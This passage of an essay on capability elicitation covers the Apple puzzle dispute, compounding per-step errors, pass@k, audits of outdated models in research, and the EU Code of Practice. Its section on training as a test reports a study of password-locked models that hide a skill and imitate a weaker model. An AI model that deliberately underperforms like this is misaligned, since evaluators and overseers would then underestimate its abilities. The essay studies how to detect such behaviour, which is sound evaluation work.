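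Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues originally scored models at zero for failing these puzzles, then removed them from a revised version. They explain that larger groups need a boat for four, which changes the structure of the puzzle, but they do not acknowledge that the original puzzles were impossible. They are right, though, that removing them does not change the models' failures with three pairs.

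Lawsen also objected that the models may have run out of tokens. At about 10 tokens a move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 discs but not for 13. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the puzzles with more than 12 discs. But Lawsen accepts that accuracy collapsed well before that size, so the limit itself can't explain the collapse. Lawsen suggests instead that models cut long answers short, and quotes one that stopped and wrote that the pattern continued. This would explain an incomplete list of moves but not a wrong move early in the list, and with eight discs the first error typically came at around move 40 of 255.

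A third puzzle involves rearranging stacks of blocks. The prompt asked for the shortest solution, but the scoring accepted any correct one. Finding the shortest solution can be far harder, so a model that followed the instructions was attempting more than the test required.

Lawsen asked four models to write a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves. The models almost always succeeded, although there were too few trials to give a firm success rate. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the models' training data. They compare the request to letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand, where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method.

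The program shows that a model can produce a general method for the puzzle, possibly from memory, but not that it can carry out that method for hundreds of moves, which the original test measured. Lawsen therefore changed the task. Whether that matters depends on whether the original claim was about solving the puzzle or carrying out a long procedure unaided, and Shojaee and colleagues wrote about both.

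### Failures that survived more help

Shojaee and colleagues themselves tried putting the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, but accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of discs. This is their best evidence of a real limit, because if the models had failed for lack of a method, supplying one should have worked.

It also fits Lawsen's result better than either side suggests, because a model that can already write the program gains little from reading the method. Both findings suggest that models have trouble carrying out the steps. Shojaee and colleagues then supplied the method for a less familiar puzzle, in which red and blue checkers have to swap sides. This made no meaningful difference either, even though the puzzle needs only 24 moves with four checkers of each colour.

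Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long answers, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten discs. The model still began to fail at about eight discs.

This makes output limits an even less likely explanation, but the help also meant that the model had to start from the middle and work out where it was in the solution each time, instead of continuing a pattern it had just produced. Some of the remaining failures may come from this extra demand.

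A more elaborate kind of help made performance worse. Two copies of the model that took turns and shared a record of the moves struggled with four or more discs. They seldom broke the rules but often went back and forth without finishing. A tester who tried only this arrangement would have badly underestimated what one copy could do.

The results were much better on river crossings. When given only puzzles with a solution, the model reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The solution takes 197 trips but almost no planning, because two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, over and over, without leaving any actor with the wrong agent. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a boat for three, and far fewer sequences of trips solve them.

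The model also had little trouble with the small puzzles that use a two-person boat, including the 11-move puzzle that most of the models Apple tested had failed. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used nearly the same prompts as Apple, so the difference probably lies in the model. When one model fails at a task and another from the same year does not, the failure is poor evidence of a limit on reasoning models in general.

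### Small errors and long answers

Accuracy can fall to zero without any sudden loss of ability. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole solution right with probability p raised to the number of moves. The table shows the result for two values of p.

| Discs | Moves | Solved if each move is 99% reliable | Solved if each move is 99.9% reliable |
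|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

At 99% reliability, accuracy goes from good to almost nothing between five discs and eight, although the model is equally reliable on every move.

But a constant error rate does not fully explain the Apple results. Suppose Claude's near-perfect score with five discs means it solved 95% of those puzzles. At the same error rate per move, it should have solved about two thirds of the eight-disc puzzles, but it solved hardly any. Errors must therefore become more frequent as the number of discs grows. Language models normally pick each token partly by chance, but this doesn't seem to cause the errors. When Shojaee and colleagues switched it off for DeepSeek-R1, the model failed slightly earlier, at eight discs instead of nine.

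*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) kept the Tower of Hanoi puzzle at ten discs and varied how many of the opening moves the models had to write. It shuffled the labels so that a memorised solution would not work. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew. The decline fitted a formula for small random errors that add up, which the paper takes as evidence against a failure of reasoning.

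That conclusion depends on what counts as reasoning. Someone who knows how to do long division but slips once in every hundred steps understands division, but can't be trusted with a very long calculation. The evidence supports the claim that the models of 2025 were unreliable over long chains of exact steps, but gives much less support to the claim that their thinking was an illusion.

*LEAD* (2026) also uses these puzzles. It puts the best strategy in the prompt and compares two ways of working. In one, the model writes the whole solution with its earlier steps in view. In the other, it sees only the current position and writes one move and the resulting position. A model that succeeds at single steps but fails at the whole puzzle can apply the rule but has trouble with the long chain. However, in the single-step version, the testing program does some of the work by keeping track of the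 position from one step to the next.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the tests to nine puzzles and to newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro. It still finds limits as puzzles grow more complex. It dates from April, so it doesn't measure how large a puzzle later models can solve.

### Answers that appeared only on request

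In the grammar and puzzle cases, models tried a task and failed. In *Learned but Not Expressed*, Shigemura (2026) studied a behavior that models seemed never to attempt. He tested whether they would ever solve a problem by what he calls non-causal means, such as divine intervention, an unexplained coincidence, or an obstacle that vanishes for no reason.

He wrote ten scenarios, such as a conflict between people or a shortage of time, and turned each into two prompts, one asking for a short story and the other for practical advice. He ran each of the 20 prompts five times on GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. None of the 300 responses contained a non-causal solution. He then asked the models directly for examples of problems solved by supernatural or unexplained means. They gave some in 75 of 90 trials, with similar rates for all three models.

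Shigemura concludes that the models have the capability but that something suppresses it in ordinary use, and he thinks their training to give responses people prefer is a likely cause. The 75 successes show that the zero was not due to ignorance. But listing miracles is a different task from ending a story with one, and a novelist who would never use a miracle to rescue a plot could still list a dozen. A closer test would have asked for the same stories with a supernatural ending.

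The zero is also less surprising than it looks. Half of the 300 responses were practical advice on problems such as a late project, for which a sensible adviser would not suggest divine intervention. In the stories, Shigemura did not count a solution as non-causal if it made sense within the story's logic, which would exclude much ordinary magic. He judged all the responses himself and did not compare them with stories written by people, which may also rarely end this way. He also did not test the same models before the training he suspects, so his data can't show that the training suppressed anything.

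Each model gave no examples in at least four of its 30 trials, 15 in all, although it could clearly do what he asked. Someone who had tried only once and got one of those failures might have reported that the model could not name a single miracle.

### When the help does the work

Lampinen's prompt contained few examples, and the models then succeeded with many different sentences. But a tester with more freedom to choose the help can easily give away the answer. *Investigating the Zone of Proximal Development of Language Models for In-Context Learning* (Cui and Sachan, 2025) applies Vygotsky's zone of proximal development to language models. It sorts questions into those a model answers unaided, those it answers only after seeing worked examples, and those it gets wrong even then.

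Researchers tested eight of Meta's Llama models on mathematics problems and on judging whether a text is for, against or neutral towards something. To measure the most that examples could help, they chose for each question the examples that most raised the probability of the correct answer. With these examples, a model with 8 billion parameters did nearly as well in mathematics as two models with 70 billion.

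But choosing examples this way requires the answer key. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model guesses at random among three answers, and a tester tries ten sets of examples for each question and keeps any set that works. The model will appear able to answer 98% of the questions, since the chance of ten wrong guesses in a row is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 2%. Cui and Sachan's method is more careful than this, but it also uses the answer to choose the examples. A practical method, which picks examples by their similarity to the question, did about 20% worse on average. With that method, the model also got some questions wrong that it had answered correctly without examples.

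One way to check for this is to give the same help to a system known to lack the ability. If a random guesser passes with the help, the help alone is enough to pass. Another way is to help with some items and test on others that the help could not have covered. The Albany team did this by testing children on made-up words.

Tools are harder to judge, because they do part of the work by design. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over letter puzzles, such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" (MNQ). Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person on such analogies. Lewis and Mitchell then found that the models did worse with a shuffled alphabet, and took this as a sign that models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting along the alphabet, which models do badly unless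 they can run a program.

Letting a program do the counting is fair in a test of analogies, because the model still has to find the analogy, but it would ruin a test of counting. The same reasoning applies to the Tower of Hanoi. A model that writes a program to print the moves doesn't carry them out itself, so its success doesn't refute the claim that models are unreliable over hundreds of steps, but it is a serious objection to the claim that they don't understand how to solve the puzzle.

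## What counts as trying hard enough before saying a model cannot do something

Researchers could retest the grammar and puzzle results because the original papers described their prompts, models and limits in detail. Most published tests of language models leave out much of this, so readers often can't tell whether a low score reflects the model or the testing method.

### Old models and unreported settings

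Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured how common the problem is. They searched OpenAlex, a large index of research, for papers published from January 2022 to April 2026, concentrating on medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, and found 18,574 that tested named language models. They had an AI model read all the abstracts, and the full text of 4,766 papers, and record which models each paper tested, with what settings, and whether it drew conclusions about those models or about AI in general. They coded a sample by hand to check the AI model's work.

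They compared models using an index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmark results into one score. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. For each paper, they calculated how far the best model tested scored below the best model then publicly available. The median gap was 10.45 points, compared with about 12 points between model generations, and the gap grew by about 4 points a year.

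The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Only 18.4% of the papers with full text gave the date of the tests, and for the rest Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers with a usable date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Gringras and Salahshoor also counted 185 papers from 2026 as testing GPT-3.5 or an older model, but only 33 of these named such a model. Most of the others identified the model only as "ChatGPT", which the audit treated as GPT-3.5.

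The missing settings are harder to excuse. Many newer models have a reasoning mode that testers can switch on or off, and 21.2% of the papers that tested such a model stated in the full text whether the mode was on. Only 5.6% of those testing a model that could use tools stated whether it had access to any, and 1.2% reported every setting that applied. Yet 52.5% of all abstracts drew a conclusion about AI in general.

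Gringras and Salahshoor argue that without details of how the model was tested, a claim about what it can do is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". "AI fails at clinical diagnosis" may mean that one small model failed when given a bare question, with no tools or web search. An abstract that omits this is about as informative as a child's file that records "Tier 2 intervention" but not the number of lessons.

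Small losses also multiply. If each of nine settings cuts a model's score by a tenth, only 39% of it remains (0.9⁹). Gringras and Salahshoor construct an example from a coding benchmark in which nine downgrades take a model from 80.8% to 9.9%. But they estimated six of the nine steps indirectly, and the other three also involve switching to an older model, so the example illustrates how losses could compound but doesn't measure the loss in a typical study.

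Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any tests, so their audit can't show that a particular conclusion was wrong. Papers with negative conclusions also did not test significantly weaker models than papers with positive ones. The lag still weakens negative conclusions more, because newer models can usually do what older ones could, whereas an old model's failure is poor evidence about a new one. Much of the problem is easy to fix. They estimate that two sentences in a typical methods section could give the exact model version, the scope of the claim and whether reasoning was on.

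### Checking the set-up

Suppose a tester gives a model 50 sets of company accounts, each with one deliberate mistake, and the model finds none of the mistakes. Before she concludes that it can't check accounts, she should read some of its attempts. Perhaps the program that opens the files crashed 20 times, and 5 times the model refused because it mistook the task for a request for financial advice. Neither failure shows whether the model can check accounts. She should fix the program and rerun those cases, and count refusals separately from wrong answers.

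METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, calls failures like the crashes "spurious". In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), a podcast interview, Barnes describes how METR's testers remove spurious failures on a practice set of tasks before running the model on the real test. A tester can then work on the set-up for as long as she likes without fitting it to the test questions. But METR warns that a tester who mistakes real failures for spurious ones will overestimate the model. It is safer to decide which failures count as spurious before seeing the test results, for instance by including program crashes but not careless arithmetic mistakes.

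The tester next checks the instructions. The model may have found the mistakes but described them in a paragraph when the scoring program required a line number. Less obvious details can matter too. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. The paper also illustrates the difference between helping a model and doing its work for it with a test of translating single French words. The tester may ask the model to act as a professional translator, but she may not paste in a French-English dictionary.

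After trying instructions, she should test the model with and without worked examples, because examples sometimes make answers worse. Cui and Sachan built a statistical model that predicts which questions examples will help with. Giving examples only for those questions took less computation than giving them for every question, and worked about as well or better.

The model also needs enough time and the right equipment. The tester should turn on any reasoning mode and check that the length limit isn't cutting answers off. If bookkeepers use a spreadsheet, the model should have one too, unless the claim is about mental arithmetic. For longer tasks it may need scaffolding, software that lets a model take many steps in a row, run programs and keep notes. Gringras and Salahshoor report METR's finding that, on some of these longer tasks, better elicitation made a much larger difference than a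 newer version of the model.

### Repeated attempts

A language model picks its words partly by chance, so the same model can fail a task once and solve it the next time. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls a single failed item "an observation rather than a diagnosis", since an unlucky run, an ambiguous question or a scoring error could also have caused the failure.

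The usual measure for repeated attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a pass@10 of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
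|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 99% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 30% | 83% | 97% | over 99.9% |

One failed attempt does little to distinguish a model that can sometimes do a task from one that never can. Suppose the tester thinks it equally likely that the model succeeds 10% of the time or never. One failure raises the probability of "never" from 50% to only 53%. Ten failures raise it to 74%, and thirty raise it to 96%.

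An average score can hide whether a model never solves a task or solves it only sometimes. One model solves 5 of the 50 sets of accounts every time and the rest never, while another solves each set 10% of the time. Both average 10% on a single run. With ten attempts at each set, the first model still solves 10% of them, but the second solves about 65% at least once.

More attempts can't correct a bad set-up. If the prompt is misleading, the model may fail a hundred times for the same reason, and those failures would be weak evidence that it can't do the task. Testers should spread their attempts over several versions of the instructions.

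A model can also get a high pass@k by guessing, just as a random guesser can pass when a tester tries ten sets of examples. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe the extreme case of an imaginary program that chooses every word piece at random. It could in principle produce any correct answer, but nobody would say it has the ability to do the task. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) avoids this problem by counting a model as capable of a task only if its chance of success, within a fixed computing budget, exceeds a chosen threshold. Tasks on which the chance is effectively zero count as out of reach, and the rest fall in between.

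That threshold depends partly on who or what has to find the right answer. A success rate of 10% is useful in programming if automatic tests can pick out the one working program in ten. It is much less useful to a bookkeeper, who would have to check ten reports to find the one that was right.

### Training as a test

If prompting fails, the tester can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the task. Greenblatt and colleagues tested how well this brings out an ability that prompting misses. They had few natural cases, so they built models with a known hidden skill. Each model performed well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise imitated a much weaker model. The researchers then fine-tuned each model without the password and measured how much of the skill came back.

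| Training used | What came back | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Good worked solutions | Nearly all the skill in coding, mathematics and multiple-choice questions | Explaining errors in code |
| Solutions from a weaker model | More than the weaker model's own level | Often well below the full skill, however many solutions |
| Marking the model's own answers right or wrong | Most of the skill in coding and in explaining errors | Mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a right answer |

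On tasks with long answers, training on one good solution was often enough to recover most of the skill, while multiple-choice tasks needed a few hundred. Training on one area usually restored skill in others too. For example, training on solutions from one branch of mathematics restored skill in the other branches.

Training on worked solutions was less effective when the model couldn't imitate them well, which is probably why it fell short on explaining errors. Training by marking the model's own answers worked on that task, but it can't get started when nearly every answer is wrong, because there is too little to reward. A tester with enough time should try both, since they fail in different situations.

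Greenblatt and colleagues caution that skills may be harder to recover in real cases. They had deliberately trained their models to be good at the tasks, which may have made the skill easier to bring back. In a small experiment, recovering a skill took two to four times as much data when models had learned to hide it from the start of training. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* adds some ordinary reasons why training on examples can miss an ability. For example, a model might do a task best by a method that no person would use, and training it to copy human solutions would then hold it back.

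Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, brought out abilities without giving the model any correct answers. They asked models that had not yet been trained to be chatbots to judge, for example, whether a solution to a mathematics problem was right. Even with a carefully designed prompt, accuracy was often no better than guessing. The researchers then had the model label a set of examples, starting from a few random labels and generally keeping changes that made each label easier to predict from the others. They also applied simple rules of logic, such as that two different answers to a problem can't both be right. Finally, they trained the model on its own labels. It did as well as a model trained on the true labels at judging mathematics and spotting common misconceptions.

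The result looked too good to the researchers, so they reran the method on other data, removed the true labels from the files and had a colleague reproduce the result with separate code. They also included a task on which the method should fail. The model had to choose the better of two poems, where "better" meant the one that mentioned the sun, an arbitrary preference it had no way of knowing. It did no better than chance, so the procedure was probably not revealing the answers to the model.

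Fine-tuning may teach a model an ability rather than reveal one it already had. Harding and Sharadin regard a fine-tuned model as, strictly, a different model. But they accept its success as indirect evidence that the original model had the ability if the fine-tuning took very little computing power compared with the original training. They also suggest measuring how hard an ability is to bring out by how much fine-tuning it needs. On this view, a model that succeeds after seeing one worked solution probably already had the skill, but a model that needs a million may well have learned the skill from them.

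### What it means for a model to have an ability

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin define a capability roughly as what a model would reliably succeed at if it "tried". They count a model as trying to do a task when that is the best explanation of its output, without assuming that models have intentions. To test for this, they propose checking that the output changes when the tester changes something that matters to the task and stays the same when she changes something that doesn't.

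A model that answers "57" when asked for 23 + 34 may be adding, or it may be following an earlier instruction to reply "57" to everything. If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the question becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" If it is following the instruction, it will still answer "57" when the numbers change, so its correct first answer is not evidence that it can add.

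The tester asks the model many questions under several sets of conditions, such as different prompts. She uses a test fixed in advance to identify and discard the outputs in which the model was not trying. If the model reliably succeeds on the rest under any one set of conditions, it has the ability. The more outputs she discards, the weaker the evidence, because a model that attempts only a narrow range of questions may be attempting only the easy ones.

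Harding and Sharadin's definition separates two effects of elicitation. They suggest that worked examples can help a model attempt the right task, while asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed once it is attempting that task. In their view, training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly changes what it attempts and leaves the ability in place. The definition is less clear about a model trained so thoroughly to refuse that nothing could make it attempt a task. Such a model might succeed if it tried, but most people would say it had lost the ability, and Harding and Sharadin acknowledge this difficulty.

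Harding and Sharadin would compare models by testing each under the conditions that suit it best, provided the prompt doesn't give away the answer. Giving every model the same prompt can be unfair, because a prompt that suits one may confuse another.

### When to stop trying

Under this definition, a model lacks an ability only if no set of conditions would bring it out, and a tester can try only some sets. Greenblatt and colleagues accept that this makes an inability difficult to show, since a prompt that nobody has found might work. Anyone who doubts a negative result can therefore say "try harder", and no experiment will prove them wrong. The same problem affects Peter Johnston's argument that a child's failure always reflects teaching that isn't yet right.

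Here too, the solution is to make a narrower claim. If the tester says "The model can't find mistakes in accounts," a critic can always object that she didn't try hard enough. She could instead report that this version of the model, with reasoning on and a spreadsheet, found none of the mistakes in 50 sets of accounts, with 30 attempts at each, after two weeks of work on the prompts and fine-tuning on 200 solved cases. Another tester can check that by repeating the test. A critic then has to name a step she left out and give some reason to think it would help. If a new method succeeds next year, her report will still be true, though less important.

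Stating a budget doesn't make it adequate, because one prompt and five minutes is also a budget. These signs suggest that a tester has done enough:

1. Her last few rounds of changes brought no real improvement on the practice tasks. If scores are still rising when her time runs out, she has shown the least the model can do, not the most.
2. When she reads the remaining failures, they look like failures at the task and not problems with the set-up.
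3. The same methods recover a known hidden skill in another model, and fail on a task like the poems about the sun, where they should.
4. She has made enough attempts to rule out the success rate that matters. To rule out a rate of 10% with 95% confidence takes 29 failures in a row, and a rate of 1% takes 299.

She should set these criteria before she starts, just as a school should set the length of a teaching trial in advance. Otherwise someone could stop early to get a low score, or keep trying until a lucky result gives a high one.

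### The European rule on elicitation

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the best-known official standard. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, summarises it in *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) as requiring developers that sign the code to use "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods that minimize under-elicitation". The methods must match both what people who might misuse the model could manage and how developers expect customers to use it. Examples include adjusting computing time, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompts. The institute also reviewed what eight leading developers had disclosed, and found reports of flexible limits on answer length in cybersecurity tests and of pass@5 in tests concerning chemical, biological,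 radiological and nuclear weapons.

The rule applies to few companies because the safety chapter covers only models that pose "systemic risk" under EU law, which presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 developers would be covered, according to a statement published by the Future of Life Institute. Signing the code is voluntary. The institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show in other ways that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act, which is binding. According to the overview, the Commission can enforce those obligations from August 2, 2026, for example by demanding information or recalling a model. The code may still influence developers that never sign it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the chapter could shape expectations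 worldwide.

"State of the art" is nearly as open to interpretation as "appropriate instruction" in American special education law. Its advantage is that it gets stricter as methods improve, so a developer can't rely on prompts that were good enough two years ago. But someone has to judge what the best current methods are, and developers know more about their own models than any regulator does. The requirement to match what likely misusers could do is easier to apply. If outsiders can fine-tune a model for a few hundred dollars, a developer that tested it only with prompts has plainly not done enough.

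### What a wrong answer costs

How hard to try depends on what happens if the finding of inability is wrong.

| Purpose of the test | The mistake to fear most | Elicitation to aim for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | Missing a dangerous ability | As strong as a capable misuser could manage |
| Choosing a product | Relying on an ability that appears only under ideal conditions | What ordinary staff will actually do |
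| Research claim | A broad conclusion from a narrow test | As wide as the claim |

If safety evaluators wrongly conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability, its developer may release it without safeguards. The developer may not be able to undo the release, especially if people can download the model. METR (2024) therefore recommends measuring what a model could do after plausible improvements, partly because others may fine-tune it later. Reliability also matters less in safety evaluations. Harding and Sharadin note that for some harmful abilities, a model succeeding in a single situation may be cause for concern.

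A firm choosing software to check its accounts has nearly the opposite problem. If a model can find mistakes only after two weeks of work by a specialist, it can't do the job for this firm's purposes. Testing the model with the staff's own prompts is right for this decision, though it would be under-elicitation in a study of the model's abilities.

How much effort is enough depends on what missing an ability would cost. Suppose a tester has found no sign of an ability but thinks there is a 5% chance that the model has it, and another month of elicitation, costing $100,000, would halve that chance. If missing the ability would cost $100 million, the extra month saves $2.5 million on average and is worth paying for. If a firm would lose only $200,000 by passing over a useful product, the month saves $5,000 on average, far less than it costs.

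In research, the harm from wrongly saying a model cannot do something depends on how readers use the claim. Doctors and legislators may read an abstract about "AI" and never see the methods section. A researcher with a small budget can still publish a useful negative result, as long as the title and abstract name the model and the set-up. A broader conclusion requires testing more models and methods.

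Trying harder also has drawbacks in a safety evaluation, because a developer that mistakes lucky guesses for a dangerous ability may hold back a harmless model. But a developer can never be sure that its elicitation was the best possible. METR's (2025) outline of a safety framework based partly on the European code therefore includes safety margins as well as state-of-the-art elicitation. For example, if a developer would add safeguards when a model scores 60% on some test, and outsiders have typically raised the scores of its earlier models by 15 points after release, the developer should add them at 45%.
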